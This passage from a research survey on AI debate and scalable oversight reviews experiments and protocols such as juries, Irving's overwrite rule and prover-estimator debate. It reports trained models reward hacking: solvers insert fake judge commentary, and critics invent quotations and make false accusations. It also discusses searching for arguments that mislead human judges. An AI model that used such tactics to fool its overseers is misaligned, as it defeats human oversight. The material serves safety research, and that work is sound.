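| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| Debate, then discussion among people | 52.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two models | 50.5% | 57.1% |

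Only the improvements for ordinary debate and the two kinds of voting were statistically significant. Consultancy made people more confident without making them more accurate, which is bad if an advocate has been searching for convincing falsehoods.

The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% probably overstates the benefit of debate. The percentages correspond to 38 and then 53 people out of 92. If everyone had guessed both times, we would expect a group that started at 41% to rise to about 50%. The consultancy group started at 51%, so we wouldn't expect guessing again to raise its score. With groups this small, the final 57.6% isn't clearly higher than chance or than the 48.8% after consultancy. The result still favours debate, but it doesn't show that debate makes people reliable judges of these questions.

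Voting can turn a small advantage into a larger one. If three judges are each right with probability $p$, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

$$3p^2 - 2p^3$$

This gives 64.8% when $p$ is 60%, but only 35.2% when $p$ is 40%. Voting therefore improves accuracy when a debate has moved most judges towards the truth, but lowers it when most of them share a mistake. A vote would thus help an attacker who has found a systematic error. Carro and colleagues calculated their voting results from answers that participants had already given, so these results don't independently confirm that debate works.

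Giving more weight to confident judges helped in this experiment because judges who were more confident after the debate were right more often. Across the debate and group-discussion conditions, 61.3% of all judgments were right, compared with 74.0% of those with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. In the detective debates, however, the most confident judges were right less than half the time, so it would be risky to rely on confidence-weighted votes without first testing whether confident judges are more accurate on similar questions. Discussion after the debate did not make groups of people more accurate: they were right 63.0% of the time before they talked and 62.2% afterwards.

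When models judged the same debates, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that drop could be due to chance. The stronger models had probably learned many of the facts in training, so the debates gave them little new information.

More worryingly, discussion in panels of identical models could favor false beliefs. Carro and colleagues told some judges to start from a true belief about the topic and others from a false one, then had them read a debate and discuss it. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, 16.5% of outnumbered judges who started from the true belief gave up the right answer, while only 8.6% of those who started from the false belief gave up the wrong one. In panels of different models, these figures were 11.1% and 27.8%, so outnumbered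 judges gave up wrong answers more often than right ones. The same pattern appeared in panels of three, but the evidence was weaker. Requiring three identical judges to agree lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. The mixed panels also gave each judge a different invented background, so the improvement may not come from mixing models.

### How both experiments can be right

Liu and colleagues gave the tricks to honest and dishonest debaters equally often, so a trick could change many verdicts without changing people's average accuracy. Carro's debaters were copies of one model with matching instructions, so neither had a deliberate rhetorical advantage. Debate may help judges reach the right answer somewhat more often, even if tricks help whichever debater uses them.

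Suppose these effects simply add up in log-odds. If $d$ is the help that debate gives the true side and $b$ is the pull of a trick, the judge picks the truth with probability

$$\sigma(d + bt)$$

Here $\sigma$ converts log-odds into a probability, and $t$ is 1 if only the honest side uses the trick, −1 if only the dishonest side does, and 0 if both or neither do. Carro's final accuracy of 57.6% corresponds to a $d$ of about 0.31, and Liu's estimate of $b$ is 0.37.

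| Who uses the trick | Judge picks the truth |
|---|---|
| Only the honest side | 66% |
| Both sides or neither | 58% |
| Only the dishonest side | 49% |

The two numbers come from different people judging different questions, so the table is only an illustration, but it suggests that a fairly ordinary trick could cancel the benefit of debate if only the liar used it. Training both sides against the same judge should teach both the trick and restore some balance. A trick that works better for falsehoods, or for one of the two roles, would still be dangerous.

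### When the judge uses what the critic knows

An opponent can't add much if the judge is just as good at finding mistakes. Elasky and colleagues tested this on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One model proposed an answer, a second copy of it acted as a critic who agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. Unlike Khan's judges, the judges here could see everything the debaters saw. The table shows the gain in macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. The last two columns show the share of correct verdicts in which the judge worked through the problem itself.

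| Debater and judge | Gain from debate over consultancy | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the first three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's objections. The false acceptance rate fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points, with little change in how often judges rejected right answers. In the last two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objection instead of checking it. The critic's advantage and the judge's checking occurred in the same pairs, so five pairs can't show which matters more. The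 size of the gain also depends on the instructions, and simpler ones reduced the first pair's gain to 7.3 points.

Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. In the three pairs where debate helped, letting the two sides answer each other left 94–99% of verdicts unchanged. In the programming tests, a second independent advocate for the proposed answer didn't provide the same benefit, so the improvement didn't come just from giving the judge more to read.

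People who expect a system to be right may not give its critic a fair hearing. In *Confirmation Bias: A Challenge for Scalable Oversight* (2026), Recchia and colleagues told evaluators that a model was correct most of the time but not always. Seeing arguments for both answers helped evaluators when the model was wrong, but the procedures the researchers tested brought no overall advantage. In a second study, people became more confident in the model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

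A critic can correct mistakes and still lower overall accuracy if the system is usually right. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right and people would otherwise accept all of them. If its critic talks people out of 40% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones, they avoid four mistakes and make nine new ones. The same critic would be very useful on answers an attacker had selected because they were false and convincing.

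### Training the debaters

Training searches for the judge's weaknesses much more thoroughly than writing one set of arguments does, and it lets the critic search for them too. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on hard mathematics problems without using the correct answers, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. In one version, the model earned a reward when the judge accepted its solution. In the other, the same model also played a critic that earned more when the judge rejected the solution.

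Without a critic, the judge accepted more and more solutions while their accuracy fell. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of the solutions contained commentary written as if by the judge or a critic. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic, and then held up. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so adding a critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without one and training on the correct answers. The stability is more valuable than the extra two points, because without an answer key nobody could tell when accuracy had peaked and training should stop.

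These results depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. In trial runs without a limit, its objections grew longer until it won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was right. Kenton and colleagues now think that debate training leads players to fool the judge unless something restrains them. However, the limit also prevents the critic from fully explaining some errors, because they take more than 150 words to explain.

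The critic behaved worse when the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning at length. It often invented quotations or falsely accused the solver of misreading the question. Letting the solver reply made the judge's verdicts more accurate, and the solver's accuracy nearly matched its accuracy with the stronger judge. But the solver's replies also became more aggressive, with capital letters and accusations against the critic.

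Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with a less favourable result. According to Kenton, the solver in that experiment became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Wells's group limited how long their model could reason because it could already solve most of the problems, and Kenton's group sees this as a key difference between the experiments. Gould and colleagues (2026) used best-of-$n$ selection instead of training. Adding a critic improved accuracy in their experiment too, but selecting the critic's most successful arguments improved it little further.

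Kenton and colleagues also trained the critic separately, using the correct answers. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the true verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or too inconsistent for the critic to learn what makes a true explanation convincing.

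## Procedures designed for judges with unknown weaknesses

Debaters trained against a judge may learn weaknesses in the judge that nobody else knows about. Researchers have therefore looked for procedures that give safe verdicts even if nobody can list the judge's errors in advance.

### Showing each person only a small piece

In 2016 Paul Christiano distinguished random mistakes from mistakes that an attacker can cause. If a person misjudges one question in a million by chance, a few colleagues can outvote them. But if a clever argument would mislead this person every time, it would also mislead ten copies of them. Christiano called the problem of building a group that is harder to mislead than any of its members "security amplification".

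His solution is to make sure that no member ever reads the whole argument:

1. One member receives the question as a sealed message and decides which smaller questions to ask about its parts.
2. Other members answer those questions, splitting them again if they are still too complex.
3. The splitting stops at pieces so simple that nobody could hide a misleading argument in them.
4. Members combine the answers, again without anyone seeing more than a small piece.

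To make "simple" precise, let $\mu(Q)$ be the probability that a well-meaning person who picks questions at random would come up with question $Q$. Its complexity is

$$k(Q) = -\log \mu(Q)$$

so a complex question is one that would take a very long time to come up by chance. Let $k_A$ be the complexity of the simplest input that misleads one person. Suppose the group can split every question down to pieces well below $k_A$, and each split produces pieces simpler than the question. An input slightly more complex than $k_A$ then reaches individual members only as harmless pieces, so an attacker needs a more complex input to mislead the group than to mislead one person. Using such groups as the members of a larger group raises the requirement again.

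The pieces of a question tend to be simpler than the question itself because many different questions contain them. Someone might ask when an event happened while investigating either the Great Depression or the Spanish flu, so this question comes up more often than either investigation. Christiano estimates that if each question splits into 16 pieces, a piece is simpler as long as anyone who saw it would have at most about a 1 in 32 chance of guessing the original question.

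Christiano guessed that a careful person would be safe with a set of $10^8$ possible inputs and unsafe with $10^{30}$. According to *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, that range corresponds to about 10 to 38 words of typical English, or to arbitrary phrases of two to seven words from a vocabulary of 10,000. People could test the lower figure. Ten people who each invent a question every 30 seconds would produce about two million in a working year. Christiano expected people trying to mislead the judge to find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would. If 100 million random questions included no attacks, the share of attacks would probably be below 3 in 100 million.

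A limit this tight allows so few possible inputs that someone could write down a person's answer to each one and replace the person with the resulting table. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* points out that anyone who doubts that many copies of a table could do a task should also doubt that these restricted people could. Wei Dai gave the example of translation, which people do well only when they see the whole sentence. Christiano accepted that the group would translate worse and might have to rely on a dictionary.

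Splitting works better for some tasks that seem to depend on intuition. Christiano played three rounds of a game in which two debaters described a picture to a judge who couldn't see it. A debater might say that the picture showed a cat because it had pointy ears, then defend that by describing the lines around the left ear. This continued until the debaters disagreed about a single pixel, which the judge could look at. Christiano believed that an honest player could win quite easily.

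Splitting a task can also introduce errors. A group that wants to help someone might first ask what the person wants, then which action would best achieve it. Both questions seem harmless, but the group ends up pursuing its own imperfect guess about the person's wishes. The iceberg argument in the OpenAI debates is a clearer example of how this applies to persuasion. It worked by changing the meaning of "the iceberg" between two steps that each seemed true. A group whose members each see only one step could be easier to fool this way than a single reader, unless someone checks whether the word means the same thing in both.

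The limit on input should therefore help against a passage that misleads through its wording, but much less against a bad combination of acceptable pieces. Christiano also considered an argument that convinces a person, still convinces them when they examine an outline of their own reasoning, and keeps convincing them at every further level. Splitting the task would never remove such an argument, but he couldn't think of a plausible example and wasn't sure it would count as misleading. He later added that this way of splitting tasks could not work on its own, though he still thought the basic approach was plausible.

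### Letting the opponent overwrite some verdicts

Another approach lets the judge see ordinary questions but doesn't rely on every answer. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. Alice argues for a claim, Bob argues against it, and the debate leads to smaller questions that the judge answers. Bob may also choose a rule $R$ that marks some questions. Whenever a marked question comes up, Bob can replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes. If $\mu$ is now the distribution of questions used to measure errors, the rule has to satisfy

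$$\Pr_{x \sim \mu}\left(R(x)=1\right) \leq \varepsilon$$

Suppose Alice's claim is false and her argument works only because the judge makes mistakes. The judge errs on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions, so Bob can mark those questions and supply the right answers, and Alice loses. But Bob may also replace right answers with wrong ones. Even a true claim therefore wins only if Alice has an argument that still succeeds whichever answers Bob changes, up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the questions.

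In the earlier example of 99 research papers, suppose the judge might be asked about any of 1,000 papers with equal probability, and $\varepsilon$ is 1%, so Bob can overwrite ten answers. If 66 of the 99 relevant papers support Alice's claim, Bob can reduce the number to 56, which is still a majority, so her argument survives. If only 50 support it, he can remove the majority by changing one answer.

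This reasoning assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob can work out where the judge is wrong. Irving is less sure what happens with realistic limits. Bob also can't write out a rule that covers every possible question, so Irving proposes saving a copy of Bob, named Cliff, before the debate starts. Cliff decides whether to mark each question and is reset to the same saved state every time, so his earlier decisions can't influence later ones. The organisers first test Cliff on a random sample of questions to check that he doesn't mark too many. However, Cliff may need to have thought through most of the debate before it begins.

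The assumption also depends on which questions people use to measure the judge's errors. A judge might be wrong on 1% of the questions that people ordinarily ask, but debaters trained to win may ask those questions far more often. If training raises their share from 1% to 50%, the judge's error rate rises to 50%, even though the judge is no worse than before. Researchers can measure errors on the questions that trained debaters ask, but the result may stop applying once the debaters train further.

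In a comment on the proposal, Dai asked how anyone could measure $\varepsilon$ when many of the important questions have no known answers to compare with the judge's. He also gave an example based on the halting problem, which is to decide whether a computer program will eventually stop. No general method can do this for every program. Dai imagined Alice and Bob debating whether a particular program stops, with the human judge replaced by an oracle that always knows whether a program stops. The programs that could help settle the question are a tiny fraction of all programs, so Bob can mark them all. Alice then loses unless she can prove her answer herself, even though the oracle makes no mistakes.

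Dai wasn't sure how relevant this was to human judges, but the example with research papers can fail in the same way. If the judge might be asked about any of a million papers, an $\varepsilon$ of 1% lets Bob overwrite 10,000 answers, including all 99 that matter. The wider the range of possible questions, the smaller $\varepsilon$ has to be for any argument to survive Bob's changes.

Irving replied to the question about measurement with two suggestions. Researchers could sometimes check the judge against a larger team with more expertise and more time, provided they know the distribution of questions. Or they could raise $\varepsilon$ until the procedure stops making progress on useful work, then lower it slightly. He admitted that the second option "isn't amazing", since the most caution that still allows useful work may be less than people need. The first option doesn't detect errors that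 the larger team shares with the judge. His reply didn't address the halting example.

### Juries and shared mistakes

Adding more judges is a simpler defence. Voudouris (2026) argues in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* that debaters can steer a debate towards a single judge's blind spots, and proposes using a jury instead. He adds that a jury helps if its members' errors are fairly independent, but can amplify errors they share.

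The earlier formula for a vote among three judges also applies to errors. If three jurors are each wrong 30% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 21.6% of the time. This rises to 30% if they always make the same mistakes. The table extends the calculation to larger juries and to a question that misleads 60% of people. The last column describes people who are wrong 20% of the time on three quarters of questions and 60% of the time on the rest, which also averages 30%.

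| Jurors | Independent errors | Fully shared errors | Question that misleads 60% of people | Mixture of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 60% | 30% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 30% | 64.8% | 24.0% |
| 11 | 7.8% | 30% | 75% | 19.7% |
| 101 | less than 0.01% | 30% | 98% | 24.5% |

If a question misleads more than half of potential jurors, a larger jury is more likely to get it wrong. In the mixture, 11 jurors do better than three, but 101 do worse than 11, because a jury that large gets nearly all the easy questions right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong. An attacker who can choose the question would choose a misleading one, so the average matters less than the fourth column.

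A jury is a strong defence against errors that differ from person to person. A search through 1,000 arguments fools the strict judge described earlier 63% of the time. The same search fools a majority of three such judges only 0.3% of the time if their errors are independent. But an attacker who pools verdicts from many people selects the arguments that mislead most of them, and a jury drawn from the same population offers little protection against those arguments.

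Partly shared errors also reduce the value of extra jurors quickly. If the errors of any two jurors have a correlation of $c$, then averaging $n$ votes removes about as much random variation as averaging this many independent votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)c}$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine language models on a panel. At that correlation, nine jurors are worth about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more jurors could never raise that above 2.6. The panel was right 72% of the time, while independent errors would have given about 94%. Choosing jurors who look different may not be enough, since *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that mixing models from different families did not by itself make their errors independent.

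Carro and colleagues report that Voudouris and two co-authors later argued that a jury needs to be tested on the worst claims an attacker could steer it towards. Their own experiments with panels don't provide such a test, because the debaters had to defend fixed statements. A better test would let an advocate search for claims that mislead one group of jurors, then check how many also mislead a jury the advocate has never seen.

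### Asking the opponent for probabilities

Prover-estimator debate addresses obfuscated arguments, in which both sides may know that some step is false but neither can find it. In this protocol, by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely they are to be true, which is easier than finding the false step.

1. Alice says whether the original claim is true, and Bob gives his probability that it is. Alice's first reward is larger, on average, the more probability Bob gives to her answer.
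2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She then offers a set of subclaims that would settle it.
3. Bob assigns a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims. Together these imply a new probability for the current claim.
4. Alice gains if the new probability differs from the old one in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
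5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and the process repeats with that as the current claim. At the end, a person judges the last small claim directly.

If $a$ is 1 when Alice says "too low", −1 when she says "too high" and 0 otherwise, her reward in each round is

$$w\,a\,(p_{\text{new}} - p_{\text{old}})$$

In the last round, $p_{\text{new}}$ is the person's verdict, 1 for true and 0 for false. The weight $w$ grows each round so that an honest Alice who finally catches Bob in an error gains more than she lost earlier.

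Suppose Alice defends a false claim with four subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither player knows which. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be false. Each subclaim then has a 75% chance of being true, but the chance that all four are true is zero, not the 32% you would get by multiplying their probabilities. If Alice picks a subclaim and says that 75% is too low, and a person immediately judges whether that subclaim is true, she gains 25 points three times out of four and loses 75 points one time in four, so her average gain is zero. She can gain on average only if she knows something about the flaw that Bob's probabilities leave out.

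Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has one that keeps her from gaining much by such predictions and needs only moderately more computing power than hers. This holds on average over many questions, so Alice may still win a particular debate with a false claim. The bound on Bob's computing power grows very quickly with the number of subclaims in each round, since he has to consider every combination of them. One factor in the bound rises from 4,096 for four subclaims to about a billion for ten.

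An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if she can also answer every subclaim she might need and her argument is stable, which means that small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a $\rho$% chance of being wrong, so a smaller $\rho$ means a more stable argument. A claim that needs all four of its subclaims has a $\rho$ of 4. If any three of the four would be enough, and all four are true, $\rho$ is 2.

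With $d$ levels of subclaims, the theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average reward of at least

$$\frac{1}{\rho^{\,d+1}}$$

For five levels, the margin is 1/64 when $\rho$ is 2 and 1/4,096 when $\rho$ is 4. A smaller margin makes it harder for training to reward honesty reliably. The procedure may also reject a true claim if Alice can find only unstable arguments for it. Mathematical proofs often depend on every step, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a proof assistant could check the mathematical parts of an argument and leave the less exact parts to debate.

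The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but training might not find it. It builds the strategy step by step by comparing Bob's probabilities with the true answers, which nobody has in the cases that matter, so it doesn't give a practical way to find one. The theorem also assumes that Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob then responds to it, and real training would have to approximate that order.

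Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave the problem of systematic human error to future procedures. Their theorem and rewards both treat the person's verdict on each final small claim as correct. If people always get a certain small question wrong, Bob does best by predicting their mistake, and Alice can choose subclaims that lead to that question. The procedure would then reward the answer that people's verdicts support, even if those verdicts are wrong.

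## Where the comparison between people and classifiers fails

Classifiers have undiscovered weaknesses, which is one reason to suspect that human judgment does too. The strength of this reason depends on how similar people are to classifiers. Wei Dai, Rohin Shah and Paul Christiano discussed this in the comments on Dai's 2018 post.

### The exchange between Dai, Shah and Christiano

Dai's post was about AI systems that sincerely try to help people. While working out what someone most wants, such a system could in effect search for inputs that the person judges badly. It could also produce mistaken moral arguments that are very hard to resist. Dai adopted the strong reading of the comparison with classifiers, that people judge sensibly only in a small region of possible inputs.

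Shah thought the analogy was weaker than it seemed. He expected people's quick value judgments to go badly wrong in unfamiliar settings, but he thought people's ability to reason explicitly and their partial awareness of what they don't know should help them notice a suspicious input. Dai agreed that intuition and reasoning check each other, and that people feel confused when the two disagree. But he added that both can err in the same direction, as when someone reasons their way to what they already want to believe, or someone can be so confident in one that they override the other. He thought this check often protects people from one another but would probably fail under heavier optimisation, and he offered Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults as possible past failures.

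Suppose intuition accepts one in ten arguments for false claims, explicit reasoning also accepts one in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated. Then only one such argument in a hundred convinces both. An advocate who has to convince only intuition has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries, but needs about 210 tries for the same chance of convincing both. If the mistakes overlap completely, reasoning adds no protection. To measure the overlap, researchers could select arguments for false claims that convince people who judge quickly, then count how many also convince readers who have an hour and instructions to look for a flaw.

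Shah came to agree, on balance, that people probably have adversarial examples of this kind. But he pointed out that explicit reasoning has worked well in environments very unlike the one people evolved in, whereas classifiers fail on inputs very close to their training data. This fits poorly with Dai's view that judgment fails as inputs become less familiar. A judge could be reliable on unfamiliar inputs and still make errors on inputs close to familiar ones, or the reverse, so the image attacks are poor evidence for Dai's version. However, reasoning's best successes come from science and engineering, where experiments expose mistakes and nobody chose the problems in order to mislead. Those successes provide little evidence about how well people would judge a moral argument that somebody selected from thousands.

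Christiano asked what the comparison adds to the fact that people behave badly on some inputs. He thought both the problem and the available remedies looked quite different from those in machine learning. Dai replied that the comparison had changed how much he distrusted people. Without it, he would have expected human failures to resemble software bugs, which appear in rare cases. Christiano saw only a mild disagreement about how important and tractable various problems are.

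The comparison is useful only if it predicts something that the fact that arguments can mislead people does not. People and classifiers differ in at least three ways that affect those predictions.

### No measure of closeness between arguments

Attacks on image classifiers are limited to small changes, which ensures that the original and altered pictures should get the same label. If the label changes, the classifier has clearly made an error. Arguments have no comparable measure of change. Adding "not" to a premise changes only a few letters but may rightly reverse the reader's view, while a complete rewrite may leave the reasons the same.

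A pair of arguments that deserve the same answer would be just as useful as a pair of nearly identical pictures. Let $p^*$ be the credence that a perfectly careful reader would have in a claim $c$ after reading either of two arguments, $a$ and $a'$, that give the same reasons. Then

$$\max\left(|p_J(c \mid a)-p^*|,\; |p_J(c \mid a')-p^*|\right) \;\geq\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_J(c \mid a)-p_J(c \mid a')|$$

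If judges are 30% confident in a claim after one version and 70% after the other, at least one figure is off by 20 points or more. We can conclude this without knowing whether the claim is true.

Researchers who attack text classifiers have had difficulty finding such pairs. *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2024) explains that attackers can't require a change to be invisible, because readers can usually see any change to a text. The paper describes four substitutes for invisibility that an earlier framework proposed, none of which is enough for arguments.

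| Requirement for the altered text | Why it isn't enough for arguments |
|---|---|
| It keeps the original meaning | Automatic checks of meaning are unreliable |
| It is grammatical | A grammatical sentence can introduce a new premise |
| It overlaps heavily with the original | One word can reverse a premise |
| It doesn't arouse suspicion | A misleading argument can look entirely normal |

The TextFooler attack automatically checks that a new sentence is close in meaning to the old one, but it still changed a film review's complaint about "paper thin supporting characters" to "paper lean favours qualities".

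The last requirement is also relevant to Shah's argument that people can notice suspicious inputs. In the earlier work, judges shown an even mix of real and altered sentences correctly identified 69.2%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Tonni and colleagues collected ratings of how suspicious such sentences seemed and trained a model to predict those ratings. In a small experiment, they used its predictions to steer an attack towards less suspicious wording. An advocate could likewise search for arguments that are convincing and unlikely to make readers suspicious. However, the ratings measured whether a sentence looked computer-altered, which is much easier to judge than whether an argument is misleading.

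A better rule for arguments would let the attacker change the wording, order and tone, but not add, remove or alter a premise. Under this rule, "nine in ten patients survive" can replace "one in ten patients dies", and a reader who responds very differently to the two has misjudged at least one of them.

Even a rule that fixes an argument's premises and lets only the wording change is imperfect, because a reader may reasonably trust a clearer version more. Experimenters could remove that reason for trust by telling readers that a program reworded a fixed list of premises. The rule also prevents an advocate from choosing which true facts to mention, so a search for misleading arguments that follows it will miss some of the most effective ones.

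Without a measure of how similar two arguments are, the finding that longer searches produce more persuasive arguments could mean that readers have strange weaknesses or that they respond sensibly to better evidence. If people are vulnerable in the way classifiers are, rewording alone should be able to change their beliefs a great deal. To test this, researchers could search for the most persuasive arguments for false claims, once with the premises fixed and once with them free to vary, and show the best arguments from each search to new readers.

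| What new readers see | Average belief if wording matters most | Average belief if content matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed premises, wording chosen at random | 40% | 40% |
| Fixed premises, best of 1,000 wordings | 65% | 44% |
| Best of 1,000 arguments with any premises | 70% | 70% |

Readers in the last column are just as easy to mislead, but they would do better to ask which facts the advocate left out than to learn to ignore style, which would hardly help them.

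### Questions without an agreed answer

Researchers can count false acceptances only where a question has an agreed answer, so they cannot measure a false acceptance rate for arguments about, for example, whether eating meat is wrong.

A commenter on Dai's post asked what it could mean for someone's values to have adversarial examples. A classifier can be wrong about what a picture shows, but there may be nothing for a person's values to be wrong about. The commenter expected to feel indifferent between two completely alien situations, and asked by what standard even a random ranking of them would be mistaken.

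Dai had no formal answer, but he suggested that some values are less arbitrary than others. In his view, a value with a deep philosophical justification has a better claim to be someone's real value than one caused by a cosmic ray striking their brain. He also suggested that values apply to a person's mental model of a situation, which can be wrong. For instance, many ineffective charities might exploit the part of the mind that estimates how much good we are doing. This second suggestion supports the comparison in cases like the charities, because whether a charity helps anyone is a factual question. It doesn't help with disputes that would remain if everyone agreed on the facts.

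People can be vulnerable to an argument that they would eventually reject. They may recognise a mistake only years later, or only after a friend points it out, and may have acted on it in the meantime. Another commenter did not account for this when arguing that the problem is hopeless if people can never identify the situations in which their values go wrong, and that if they can, their complete values, which include this ability, never go wrong at all.

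People can be manipulated even on questions that have no agreed answer. Dai pointed out that an attacker can easily measure success by checking whether the target has adopted the desired value, whereas a defender has to distinguish manipulation from useful discussion. Adversarial training has the same difficulty as the defender, since it needs the correct label for every attack. This supports Christiano's view that the remedies differ, at least for questions of value.

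It also means researchers can't test whether people accept more false moral claims as the search for persuasive arguments gets stronger. They could instead test whether a search can lead similar groups to opposite conclusions that each group continues to endorse. They could randomly divide people into two groups and show one the best arguments they can find for a policy, and the other the best arguments against it. Each group would then read what the other had read, and everyone would give their opinion again a month later.

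If the groups end up with similar views, reflection has corrected any effect of the order in which they read the arguments, and their shared view could be a standard for judging earlier ones. If their views remain far apart, the order has influenced at least one group, because it was assigned at random. The experiment wouldn't show which group was closer to the truth, and the groups could also agree because the same argument misled both.

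### Whether attacks on people would look strange

The changes that fool a classifier often look like noise, which suggests that some meaningless string of words might powerfully affect people. In an online discussion of a short story about patterns of light that take over people's minds, one commenter thought such patterns could exist, because the eye sends the brain a great deal of information and a network that complicated ought to have a vulnerability somewhere. The commenter also observed that adversarial examples that work on many differently trained AI systems tend to look more reasonable to people.

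Another commenter replied that this observation undermines the fear. If one input fools minds with very different designs, the cause must be something shared by any mind that is good at interpreting what it sees, rather than an accident in one network. An input that works on most people should therefore be recognisable. The first commenter's human example was cults, which rely on familiar methods. Cults also respond to each member's behaviour over a long period, which no single image or passage can do.

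*Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* provides the best support for this reply. For each of 200 pictures, the researchers made changes intended to fool 270 image classifiers and averaged them. People who saw only the averaged change, amplified to make it visible, picked the object in the original picture from a list of 20 about 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% by guessing. A separate network given changes made with a single classifier did no better than chance on the same task.

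The averaged changes also reduced accuracy more, even though one of the four test classifiers was the one used to make the single-classifier changes. The four correctly labelled 81.8% of the original pictures, 63.3% after the single-classifier changes and 13.2% after the averaged ones. The part of the change that covered the object caused most of the drop. On its own, it cut accuracy to between 32% and 37%, while the part covering the background left it above 60%.

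However, people recognised these changes only when they saw them in isolation. The changes usually looked like a faint negative of the object and weakened the features that identified it. An advocate might do something similar by playing down the best reason against a claim. Readers who would understand the trick if someone showed it to them might still not notice it in the text.

Experiments with metamers, different inputs that a system treats as the same, also support the reply. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) adjusted random noise until a late stage of a network responded to it as it would to a particular natural input, such as a photograph of a dog. The network still classified the result as a dog, but people did little better than chance at identifying it. Across many networks,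 people were much better at recognising the metamers that other networks also recognised. So the inputs that looked meaningless to people mostly depended on the peculiarities of one network.

Language models provide a counterexample. In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025), Duan, Zhao and colleagues used two models to search for garbled versions of ordinary sentences. They shuffled the words, added punctuation, and repeatedly swapped in fragments that made it easier for the models to reconstruct the original. People find the results nearly unreadable, but five other models could answer questions about them.

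| Text the five models received | Correct, questions about invented facts | Correct, simple arithmetic problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 88% |
| Shuffled, with added punctuation | 54% | 27% |
| Garbled by search | 80% | 54% |

An input can therefore work on many models without looking meaningful to people. But these models were correctly recovering a meaning rather than making a mistake, and the garbled text kept many of the original's key words. Language models also resemble one another much more than they resemble people. The result weakens the general rule but gives little reason to expect gibberish to persuade people.

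*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that adversarial changes that seem uninterpretable rely on the same underlying patterns as the features people recognise. If that is true of people too, a phrase that persuades for no obvious reason might still work through an ordinary cue such as familiarity. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) reports that a single change designed to work on many pictures is easier for people to interpret than a standard one, but carries a much weaker signal. If writing has the same trade-off, the equivalent would be a stock phrase that helps almost any argument a little.

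None of this rules out an input that works on only one person. Guo and colleagues designed their altered pictures for particular neurons in one monkey, and people couldn't detect the smallest changes. Feather and colleagues consider whether each person might have their own metamers. They say researchers can't yet search for these as they do with networks, because the search requires detailed access to internal responses. They doubt that such peculiarities are inevitable, since changes to training and design made their networks less peculiar. *MAME* describes a way to explore metamers using people's perceptual feedback, which may eventually help settle the question.

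An argument that spreads from person to person must also survive being repeated inaccurately. In another online discussion, a commenter suggested that the most dangerous ideas would be self-repairing. If someone repeated such an idea slightly wrong, the next person's natural reactions would restore it. A precise pattern of flashing lights could not spread this way, because a small copying error would ruin it. The commenter expected successful ideas of this kind to look like exaggerated ordinary human nature.

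The evidence on shared weaknesses suggests that defenders should mostly look for familiar rhetoric, whereas the comparison with classifiers suggests watching for bizarre inputs. Researchers could test which is right by searching for arguments that persuade many people, without requiring the text to look normal. They would then show new readers pairs of arguments for the same claim, one selected by the search and one rejected, and ask which is more persuasive and why. If readers usually pick the selected argument and give similar reasons, the search has found recognisable rhetoric. If they do no better than chance, but the selected arguments still persuade new people, the search has found something persuasive that readers can't recognise.

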